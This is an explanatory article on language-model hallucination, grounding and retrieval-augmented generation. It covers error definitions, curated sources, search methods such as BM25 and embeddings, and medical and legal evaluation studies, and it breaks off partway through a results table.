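# Keeping language model answers factual: curated sources, checks, benchmarks and their limits

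## What factuality, grounding and hallucination mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and companies build them into search engines, legal research services and tools for clinicians. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain statements that are false or that no source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers try to prevent hallucinations by controlling which documents the model can draw on, how those documents are searched and how the model writes its answer, and they check the finished text for any that remain. To judge whether these methods work, researchers need a definition of an error, but they do not agree on one.

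### How a language model produces text

A model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually follow get higher probabilities. Further training turns this base model into an assistant that answers questions. The basic procedure has no step for looking up a statement or checking whether it is true.

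For well-documented facts, the likely continuation of a text is usually also the true one. Thousands of pages name Paris as the capital of France, for example. Errors arise when the training text contains a pattern but not the particular fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model had learned the regular form of sentences about birthdays, so it gave a plausible date each time. But a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes.

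In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but little-known ones. The models declined more often when the item did not exist, and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that the training text contains enough about an obscure item to prompt a guess, but too little to make the guess right.

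Facts that change pose a separate problem. In a hypothetical example, a hospital pharmacist asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a patient with severe kidney disease. For years the official label allowed such patients 100 mg a day, but the manufacturer then lowered the limit to 50 mg because the drug builds up when the kidneys clear it slowly. If the model answers closed-book, meaning without search or documents, it relies on training data that may contain the old figure far more often than the new one. It is then more likely to answer 100 mg, twice the current limit.

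### Factuality and grounding

Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Grounding is whether the source that the model received, or the one that it cites, supports the statement. A reader can settle grounding with only the answer and the source on the desk. Factuality needs an authority outside both, and people may dispute which authority that is. The pharmacist's question can go four ways:

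| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | 50 mg, copied from the current label | 100 mg, copied faithfully from the old label |
| **Not grounded** | 50 mg, produced from training, while the passage supplied covers only patients with healthy kidneys | 75 mg, a figure that appears in no document |

The answer from the old label is the most misleading of these, because a pharmacist who follows the citation finds 100 mg on an official document, and any check that compares the answer with its source will pass it. The correct but ungrounded 50 mg does the patient no harm, but the pharmacist cannot tell it from the invented 75 mg, since neither figure is in the passage.

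Whether an answer is correct also depends on how the question is worded. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the user asked who holds the office today. It would be right if the user asked who held the office according to the document. Similarly, 100 mg is the correct answer if a pharmacist asks what the old label allowed.

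A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported. This definition covers all four cells except the current dose from the current label.

An ungrounded claim may contradict the source or simply lack support in it. If the current drug label lists 50 mg and the model writes 75 mg, the label contradicts the claim, and a reader can reject it using the label alone. If the model adds that patients should take the drug with food, and the label doesn't mention meals, the claim is unsupported. It may well be true, but the reader has to check another source to find out.

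Citations can also fail. A reference failure occurs when the cited source does not exist or the citation identifies it wrongly. An example would be the model crediting its 75 mg to a handbook of kidney dosing that nobody ever published. If the model instead credits 75 mg to the drug's real label, that is a content failure, because the source exists but does not contain what the model attributes to it. Fan and colleagues give an example from their own field. A model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with the correct details, but described the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

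Content failures are harder to notice than reference failures, because the link opens and the title fits. They also seem harder to remove. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of late 2025, in its "thinking" mode on research questions. Web search cut its reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they could not read the full text of many papers they cited.

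### Where researchers draw the boundary

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word hallucination to research on machine translation, where it described only translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the input document did not support, even if it was true. Once models answered questions without any document, many researchers began using it for fluent statements that are factually wrong.

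Current studies still divide along these lines. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a measure of truth alone, in which a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) uses the web to check answers for factual errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed largely at Meta, separates hallucination from factuality. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. Under this definition, a model that answers 100 mg, and whose training ended before the label changed, has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Fan and colleagues similarly exclude retrieval errors and stale training data. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic benchmark, counts both statements that contradict verifiable knowledge and statements, even correct ones, that the input does not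 support.

Applied to the pharmacist's question, three of these definitions give different verdicts on the same answers:

| The model's answer | OpenAI | Bang and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg, although the document supplied is the old label | no error | hallucination | hallucination |
| 100 mg, copied from the old label supplied | error | no hallucination | hallucination |
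| 75 mg, found in no document | error | hallucination | hallucination |

A system whose only fault was an out-of-date collection of labels could therefore have no hallucinations under one definition and many under another.

Researchers also disagree about claims that nobody can verify. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, also counts unverifiable information when a model presents it as fact. Even when researchers use the same terms, they may define them differently. Many papers call a claim that contradicts the source "intrinsic" and one that the source can neither confirm nor refute "extrinsic", but Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides factual errors into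 fabrications and contradictions of established knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these overlapping schemes as a serious obstacle to comparing benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues ask what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations would measure. They propose that every study state what it takes as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source prevails when two conflict. This would make results easier to interpret, but researchers would still have to decide which source should prevail for each task. For a dosing question it is the current label, and for a summary of an old document it is the document itself. Hallucination rates from studies that made different choices are not directly comparable.

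### From claims to answers

Studies also count hallucinations in different units. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. "The maximum is 50 mg a day, in a single morning dose" contains two claims. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinations, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination.

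The second figure can be much larger than the first. Suppose the pharmacist's model writes answers of 18 claims each, and every claim has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Each claim is then right with probability 0.985, and all 18 are right with probability 0.985^18, or about 0.76. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.985^18 ≈ 0.24,

so about 24% of answers contain an error. For *n* claims with an error probability of *p* each, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the same 1.5%, answers of 5 claims would contain an error 7% of the time, and answers of 40 claims 45% of the time.

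Errors are usually not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. A model that works from the wrong drug label is likely to get the dose, the interval and the monitoring advice wrong together. Earlier errors can also lead to later ones. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the same conversation.

Clustering of this kind lowers the answer-level error rate, because the same number of errors falls in fewer answers. If 100 answers contain 18 claims each and 1.5% of claims are wrong, there are 27 errors among 1,800 claims. If the errors are independent, about 24 answers contain at least one. If there are always three errors in each affected answer, only 9 answers are affected. The same claim-level rate of 1.5% can therefore mean anywhere from 2 affected answers, if the errors fill one answer and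 half of another, to 27, if each error is in a different answer.

Published figures show the gap between claim-level and answer-level error rates, but rarely its cause. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models released up to 2025, reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that it made 7.2 correct claims per answer. If errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one. The chart reports that 4.8% of answers contained a *major* error. Errors clustering in the same answers may explain part of the difference, but these figures cannot show how strongly they cluster because the claim-level figure counts errors of any severity.

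Longer answers can also offset gains in the accuracy of individual claims. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's comparison of that model with its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged hallucinations. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but answers contained an error only 3% less often because the newer model made more claims in each. Similarly, if the pharmacist's model above cut its error rate from 1.5% to 1.2% per claim but lengthened its answers from 18 claims to 22, the share of answers with an error would fall only from 23.8% to 23.3%.

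Neither unit suits every purpose. For a pharmacist who needs one number, an invented remark about meals later in the answer matters less than whether that number is right. Alansari and Luqman use a separate label, partial hallucination, for answers that address the main question but add fabricated details. Liu and colleagues count the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains a single false claim.

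### The order of the safeguards

A model can give the same wrong dose for several reasons. Huang distinguishes between choosing what evidence to look for, choosing which source to trust, and using the passages the model receives. To find the cause, Huang suggests giving the model a verified passage directly. If the error disappears, the fault was in the sources or the search. The safeguards address these same three steps.

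The process starts with curated sources, which are documents that someone has judged authoritative before adding them to the collection and that someone keeps current. Replacing the old label removes the source of the 100 mg answer. Next, in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from. If the search returns only the passage on healthy kidneys, the model has nothing in which to ground a dose for impaired kidneys. The model then writes the answer and cites its sources. At this step, it can still write 75 mg even if the passage it was given is correct.

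If the passages do not settle the question, the model can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Abstention depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The draft then goes through an automatic check, often by a judge model that compares each claim with the passages. This check can catch the invented 75 mg, but it will pass the outdated 100 mg if it has only the old label for comparison. Finally, the pharmacist can check the date on the label before anyone dispenses the drug.

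## Choosing and maintaining the sources

Replacing the old drug label prevents the outdated 100 mg answer only if someone notices that the label has changed, so someone has to keep curating the sources for as long as the system runs.

### What curation involves

Curators first decide which publishers or documents to admit. A hospital pharmacy might admit official drug labels and national guidelines but leave out health news sites. Some developers choose document by document. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Mao and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's database of herbs and supplements. They started with 26 of its 317 entries, all of which had extensive clinical data, including some that the centre's clinicians often look up.

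Curators also rank the documents, since even good sources differ in authority. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a German guideline for cancer of the mouth. The guideline is in class S3, the highest German class for methodological quality. Each of its recommendations has a grade, from A for a strong recommendation to "expert consensus" where evidence is lacking. A model that receives a recommendation without its grade can present an opinion as a firm rule.

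Each document also needs a record of its date, version and jurisdiction. This information is usually on the title page, but the search program works with short passages. Vollmer and colleagues, for example, split their 156-page guideline into pieces of about 400 tokens. Unless developers attach the date and country to every piece, the model may be unable to distinguish a 2021 German passage from a newer one written for another country.

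When a new version appears, curators have to take the old one out of use. The two drug labels in the pharmacist's example differ by a few words, so a search that matches wording could return either. Curators can delete the old label, or mark it as superseded so that the search skips it unless the pharmacist asks what the old label allowed. They also have to watch for retractions, because a hospital's copy of an article stays in its collection even after the journal withdraws the article.

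Licensing limits all of these choices. Publishers hold the copyright in many textbooks and journals, and an operator may need their permission to copy the text into a collection and show passages to users. Without permission, the collection may have to rely on an abstract or a free source even if the curators consider the paid one better.

### Closed collections, approved websites and the open web

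In a closed collection, the model can search only documents that the operator has stored. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Evrópuvefurinn, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Its collection holds about 670 articles that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. Google's Gemini model uses RAG to answer from these articles and cites them.

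OpenEvidence, an assistant for health professionals, works on a larger scale. Masanneck and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* that it searches the company's own index of biomedical literature. They found no detailed technical description of the system, but in their tests it never cited a news site, blog or general health portal.

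An approved list of websites is less work to maintain. The AI search company Perplexity lets developers restrict a search to domains they name, so the model can use new pages on those sites as soon as the search engine finds them. But the list includes everything on an approved site, along with any old guidance the publisher has left online.

Evrópuvefurinn has a second mode that searches the open web, where the model can use any page the search returns. The model is instructed to prefer a list of trusted domains and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, but these instructions had little effect. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the same 287 questions with and without the list, 21% of citations went to listed domains with it and 12% without it. Perplexity's setting, by contrast, restricts the search itself. An operator who says an assistant "uses trusted sources" could mean either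 arrangement.

Small technical changes can also alter which sources a model cites. In the service's own web answers, Gemini never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The experiment with the list used the same model and search tool but collected citations in a different format, a few days apart. There, Gemini cited RÚV 50 times in each version.

### Comparisons with the same model

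The clearest way to test curated sources is to change the sources and keep the model the same. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) did this with 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered each question using the website of Japan's national Cancer Information Service (CIS), using Google results, and with no sources. The CIS website covered half of the questions. The other half came from topics raised on Yahoo! Answers that the website did not cover.

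A clinician reviewed the answers and referred doubtful ones to a physician with long experience in cancer information. They counted invented names and false statements as hallucinations, along with unsupported claims that could cause medical harm.

| Sources and model | Questions answered, of 62 | Answers with a hallucination | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
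| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| None, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The rates in the last column differ from the published ones, which divide by all the questions asked and so count a refusal as an answer without a hallucination. The published rates for the Google chatbots on the questions that CIS covered are 6% and 10%. The rates per answer given are 14% and 11%, still far below the 39% and 48% for the same models without sources.

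On the questions that CIS did not cover, Google results did not reduce hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated in 6 of 16 answers (38%) and GPT-3.5 in 11 of 22 (50%), compared with 35% and 32% without sources. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both chatbots using Google results named turkey tail, a claim without medical evidence. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search results contained misinformation, but they did not check the pages.

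These numbers are small, and the chatbots did not all answer the same questions. Using Google results instead of CIS raised the odds of a hallucination an estimated 9.4-fold (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 17.5). Both models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Masanneck and colleagues ran a similar comparison in March 2025 with three Perplexity models. They asked 130 questions based on guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, four times each, first with the open web and then with only the academy's website and its journals' site. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it. Restricting the search raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the weakest model, and from about 80% to 88% and 89% for the other two. The share of wrong answers hardly changed in the two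 stronger models, so most of their gain came from answers that had been incomplete or slightly inaccurate.

This design favours the restricted search, because the questions came from the publisher whose sites it used. Masanneck and colleagues point out that OpenEvidence, which searches a much wider literature, also did well, answering 82% correctly. They suggest repeating the test with American questions and European guidelines. That would show how much of the gain came from good sources in general and how much from having the document that contained the expected answer.

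In the 2026 Icelandic comparison, the gap in accuracy nearly disappears. Five social science students with knowledge of European affairs reviewed answers from the service's two modes. They judged that the model addressed the question in 48.5% of reviews when it used the closed collection and 91.5% when it searched the web. Among answers that addressed the question, 89% from the collection and 85% from the web were factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers considered 87% of the collection's answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% from the web.

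Reviewers objected to the web answers mainly because of their sources. In 35% of these answers, a reviewer marked at least one cited page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, often because it was an opinion piece or came from a partisan outlet. The figure for answers based on the collection was 6%, but the two are not comparable because reviewers could mark the collection's articles only as outdated. Answers with a marked source read about as well as the others, and reviewers did not find significantly more hallucinations in them, so a reader would have had to open the links to notice the problem.

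Vollmer and colleagues gave five models 50 questions on the mouth cancer guideline, with and without passages from it. According to a judge model, the passages cut hallucinations from 42% to 4%. Human experts also rated the answers. They weren't told which ones drew on the guideline but guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their ratings may reflect what they expected. The judge model's ratings agreed closely with the experts' and could share the same bias. Accuracy rose most in the weaker models, while the fall in hallucinations was consistent across all five.

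Curated sources do not always help. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models on questions about antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment*, a knowledge base improved the results of DeepSeek's R1 models but made no significant difference to its Chat models.

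### How curated collections fail

When a collection does not contain the answer, the model may fill the gap from its training. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a system that checks prescriptions against the leaflets in drug packages. The model hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions without the leaflets and on 10 with them. Eight of those 10 hallucinations were errors about drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. A leaflet may not cover a particular combination of drugs, and the researchers suggest that the model went beyond the text it was given.

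Developers can decide in advance what a chatbot does when its sources don't cover a question. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes two opposite choices. A version of the chatbot Woebot lets its language model answer when the curated library is insufficient, then filters the text. TeaBot, which helps users question negative thoughts, can abstain when its confidence is too low. Evrópuvefurinn's model usually responded that the collection did not hold enough information.

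A collection of reliable documents can still become outdated. Evrópuvefurinn's articles date from Iceland's previous attempt to join the European Union, which stalled in 2013, and the service was preparing to answer questions about a referendum in August 2026. An old collection can also distort a test. Vollmer and colleagues ran some of the models in July 2026 but graded answers against the March 2021 version of their guideline, so a model could have lost marks for correctly following newer evidence.

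Mao and colleagues plan to add new literature to their herb database regularly. This keeps a collection current but makes it more likely that two documents disagree. Sometimes one has replaced the other, and recorded dates show which to use. But current guidelines from different countries can also differ, and the right one then depends on where the patient is. Masanneck and colleagues propose a program that chooses the approved websites for each question according to the medical field and the user's role. Little is known about how well deployed systems handle such conflicts. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 157 studies of retrieval in health care, found that 89% tested their systems only offline. Few of the rest examined how the system handled contradictions.

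False material can also enter a collection that people trust. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania and published information about it to see whether chatbots would recognize it as fake. Several chatbots described it as real. Three researchers in India then cited the invented papers as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their article, according to Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. A collection that admitted every peer-reviewed article would have included this one until somebody acted on the retraction.

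Planting a claim on the open web takes little effort. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reports that both companies' systems told users he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist, a claim he had made up and posted on a personal web page. According to Einarsson and colleagues, assistants were repeating it within a day. They also cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the responses tested. The network published millions of articles a year. Later research attributed the repetition mainly to questions on which little reliable material exists. Such gaps are common in small languages like Icelandic and in the first hours after an event.

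Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has seen the same problem with breaking news. Since February 2026, its staff have tested Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims just before publishing their own checks. Some models wrongly identified images as coming from Iran or Israel, and treated AI-generated political banners and a fake council poster as genuine.

Curators who use language models can introduce errors too. Evrópuvefurinn took its list of trusted domains from an Icelandic fact-checking site that compiles material with the help of a language model. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the site's biases could have carried over into their system. They used the site only to guide the choice of sources, not as content for answers, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

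### Fewer errors against fewer answers

In most of these comparisons, the system with narrower sources makes fewer errors but leaves more questions unanswered. One way to weigh errors against unanswered questions is to score a useful answer as +1, an answer with an error as −*k*, and a refusal as 0. If using the wider sources adds *a* useful answers and *e* answers with errors, they are worth using when *k* is less than *a*/*e*.

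For every 100 reviews of the Icelandic service, the closed collection produced about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones, while the web produced about 78 accurate and 14 inaccurate. The web added roughly 35 accurate answers and 8 inaccurate ones, so it was the better choice unless an inaccurate answer did more than four times as much harm as an accurate one did good. This calculation ignores the quality of the sources, which matters to a public body because it in effect endorses the pages it cites.

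The cancer study gives a different result. GPT-4 gave 22 answers without hallucinations whether it used the CIS website or Google, but with Google it also gave 8 with hallucinations. Google did let it answer some questions that it could not answer from CIS. Removing the sources added 17 answers without hallucinations and 23 with them. That would be worthwhile only if a false answer about cancer did less than three-quarters as much harm as a sound one did good, which is hard to believe.

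As general models improve, a curated index may not guarantee fewer errors than they make. Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports on a 2026 comparison in which UpToDate's clinical assistant declined one in five real questions from doctors. Reviewers flagged 52 errors, including omissions, in OpenEvidence's answers, compared with 8 to 21 for each of three general models. The makers of both clinical tools dispute the results.

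Operators can reduce the drawbacks of narrow sources without allowing the whole web. Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the service's own articles to the sources that its web mode prefers, because reviewers noticed that this mode sometimes missed them. They also recommend widening the collection and keeping it current. They are more cautious about strict approved lists, which give whoever maintains them editorial power over what the public can learn from the service.

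A wider collection would not have prevented every refusal in the cancer study. GPT-4 declined 9 of the 31 questions that the CIS website covered. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed the relevant text or that the database was poorly structured. But GPT-3.5 answered 30 of those 31 questions from the same website, so GPT-4 may also have declined some questions even when the search had found the relevant text.

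## Finding the right passages

Even when a collection contains the answer, the model sees it only if the search program picks the right passages. In a typical RAG system, developers split the documents into passages in advance. For each question, the program scores the passages for relevance, ranks the best candidates and gives the top few to the model.

### Splitting documents

A badly placed cut can change what a passage appears to mean. Suppose the heading "Severe renal impairment" ends one passage of the drug label and the 50 mg limit begins the next. Nothing in the second passage then shows which patients the limit applies to. To avoid this, developers can let neighbouring passages overlap or cut only at natural boundaries. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) cut Korean statutes and decrees between articles and kept each article's subdivisions together, which produced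 41,389 passages. Longer passages are more likely to keep a rule with its conditions, but they mix topics, which makes them harder to match to a question.

### Matching words and matching meaning

The standard method of keyword search is BM25, a formula from the 1980s and 1990s. It gives a passage D a score for a question Q by adding up a contribution from each word q in the question:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L))

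IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is, and it makes rare words count far more toward the score than common ones. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 passages, a word found in 3 of them has an IDF of about 8.0, a word found in 1,000 has 2.3, and a word found in 9,500 has 0.05.

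The rest of the formula depends on f, the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The constant k₁ limits the effect of repetition. At the common setting of 1.2, in a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, three multiply it by 1.57, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. |D| is the length of the passage and L is the average length. The constant b, often 0.75, sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages, which contain more words of every kind. At these settings, a single occurrence in a passage twice the average length multiplies the IDF by 0.71 instead of 1.

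Embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes a vector for every passage in advance and one for the question when the user asks it. It then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the question, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

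Each method misses passages that the other finds. In the hypothetical examples below, each collection has 10,000 passages of equal length. The keyword scores follow from the formula, and the similarities are invented but plausible.

| Question | Passage | Keyword score | Cosine similarity | Combined, 30:70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "section 162C penalty" | Section 162C, which mentions a penalty once | 10.3 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
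| | Section 126C, which mentions a penalty three times | 3.7 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| "how much for someone with bad kidneys" | "In severe renal impairment, do not exceed 50 mg daily" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| | "Donor kidneys travel on ice" | 5.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Embedding search puts the wrong statute first because two sections about penalties mean nearly the same thing, and the section number hardly affects the vector. Keyword search finds the right one because few passages contain "162C". But keyword search fails on the question about kidneys, which shares no words with the passage that answers it.

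Hybrid search combines the two scores. The last column shows a weighted average of the keyword score (30%), first divided by the highest keyword score for that question, and the cosine similarity (70%). Both correct passages now come first. With equal weights, however, the passage on donor kidneys would rank above the dosing advice, with 0.65 against 0.40, so developers have to test the weights on real questions.

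Many systems then apply a reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well the passage matches the question. This is a closer comparison than matching two vectors computed separately, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection, so the reranker usually scores only the candidates from the initial search.

### Measuring the search

Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* passages that are relevant. Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top *k*. Suppose a collection contains five relevant passages and a search finds four of them in its top ten. Precision at 10 is 40% and recall at 10 is 80%. If two of the top three are relevant, precision at 3 is 67% and recall is 40%. Extending the list to 50 might bring in the fifth relevant passage, raising recall to 100% and cutting precision to 10%.

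Kim and Lee measured recall on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government, counting the provisions cited in the official expert answers as relevant. Recall at 200 was 29% for keyword search and about 32% for both embedding and hybrid search. Depending on the method, the top 200 passages included none of the cited provisions for 52% to 56% of the questions. Citizens described their situations in everyday language, while the statutes used technical terms.

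The test was especially hard for keyword search because the researchers removed questions that named a law. It may also understate how well all three methods work, since a provision the expert did not cite could still support a correct answer.

Reranking helped much more than combining the methods. It raised the hybrid search's recall at 20 from 17% to 29%, close to the search's 32% recall at 200. The reranker moved most of the relevant provisions in the top 200 into the top 20, but it could not recover those the initial search had missed.

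Few medical studies report such figures. Zhao and colleagues reviewed retrieval in health care and found that only 47 of 157 studies evaluated the search separately from the final answer.

### When passages make answers worse

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how search affects medical answers. The study used 100 questions from patients on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing examination. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each question with and without retrieved passages. MedCPT, a search program designed for biomedical text, returned 16 passages per question from research abstracts, clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference work and Wikipedia.

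Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations. They compared the passages with the statements that a correct answer had to contain, and counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. They also matched the models' citations to the passages and judged whether the answers were accurate and complete.

Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the required statements. Results were worse for the examination questions, whose long case histories contained many details that the search could match but that did not matter to the answer.

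The models also used the passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of the roughly 3.5 relevant passages per question, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. With the passages, the share of its answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers in 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of required statements that Llama's answers covered also fell, by 5.4 percentage points, while GPT-4o's coverage hardly changed. The differences are small, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error, but there is no sign in these results that this search made the answers more accurate.

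Some errors came directly from the passages. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic book character Poison Ivy, because the search had returned pages about her and a 1992 film. When asked for the safest amount of the painkiller Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several of the studies it received used that as the standard adult dose. Both models correctly said how long a person's flu lasts when they had no passages, but gave the length of the flu season when they received passages about past epidemics.

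Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. However, the low share of relevant passages does not depend on either model, because MedCPT retrieved the passages. Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model on five sets of medical examination questions, and no search method was consistently best.

Two additions to the pipeline worked better. The researchers trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove passages that looked irrelevant. The system also searched with the model's first answer instead of the question. A first answer is more likely to contain the terms that medical texts use, and the share of passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over answering without passages. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and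 nothing on the other three, where it already scored well. However, a wrong first answer could steer the search towards passages that appear to confirm it.

The experiments did not identify a best number of passages. Without the additions, Llama scored 62% on one set with no passages, 56% with one, 58% with 16 and 64% with 32. On another set, it scored 67% with none and 64% with 32. More passages raise the chance that the answer is among them but usually bring in more irrelevant text.

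Kim and Lee also argue that finding more of the relevant law can itself make answers worse. They gave the top 20 passages to GPT-4o and to EXAONE-3.5, a Korean model, and compared the answers with the experts'. Good ranking within the top 20 was associated with better answers in half of their 36 statistical tests, mostly for GPT-4o. Higher recall at 200 was associated with worse answers in four. They attribute this to information overload, but the models always received 20 passages, however many relevant ones the search had found in its top 200. Four significant results in 36 tests is also not far above the two expected by chance, although all four pointed the same way.

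Unlike the medical study, this one found that passages helped somewhat. The share of GPT-4o's answers that matched the expert's conclusion and reasoning rose from 10% to 13–14%, and the share that matched neither fell from 49% to 41–43%. Kim and Lee attribute over 70% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to misinterpreting the law and only about 27% to relying on the wrong law. But GPT-4o, as the judge model, assigned these causes after seeing only the question and the two answers, not the passages. Since the search missed every cited provision for about half of the questions, it may have caused more of the errors than these percentages suggest.

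### Relevant but insufficient

A passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" web error its name. A passage explaining that the error means the server cannot find the page is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

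Rashtchian and Juan, who work at Google, developed a test for this problem with their co-authors. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible, definitive answer, and insufficient if they are incomplete or contradictory. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. The old drug label is therefore sufficient context for the outdated answer of 100 mg.

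The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions and their passages by hand. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. Three leading models of 2024 gave these results:

| Model | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| | insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
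| | insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
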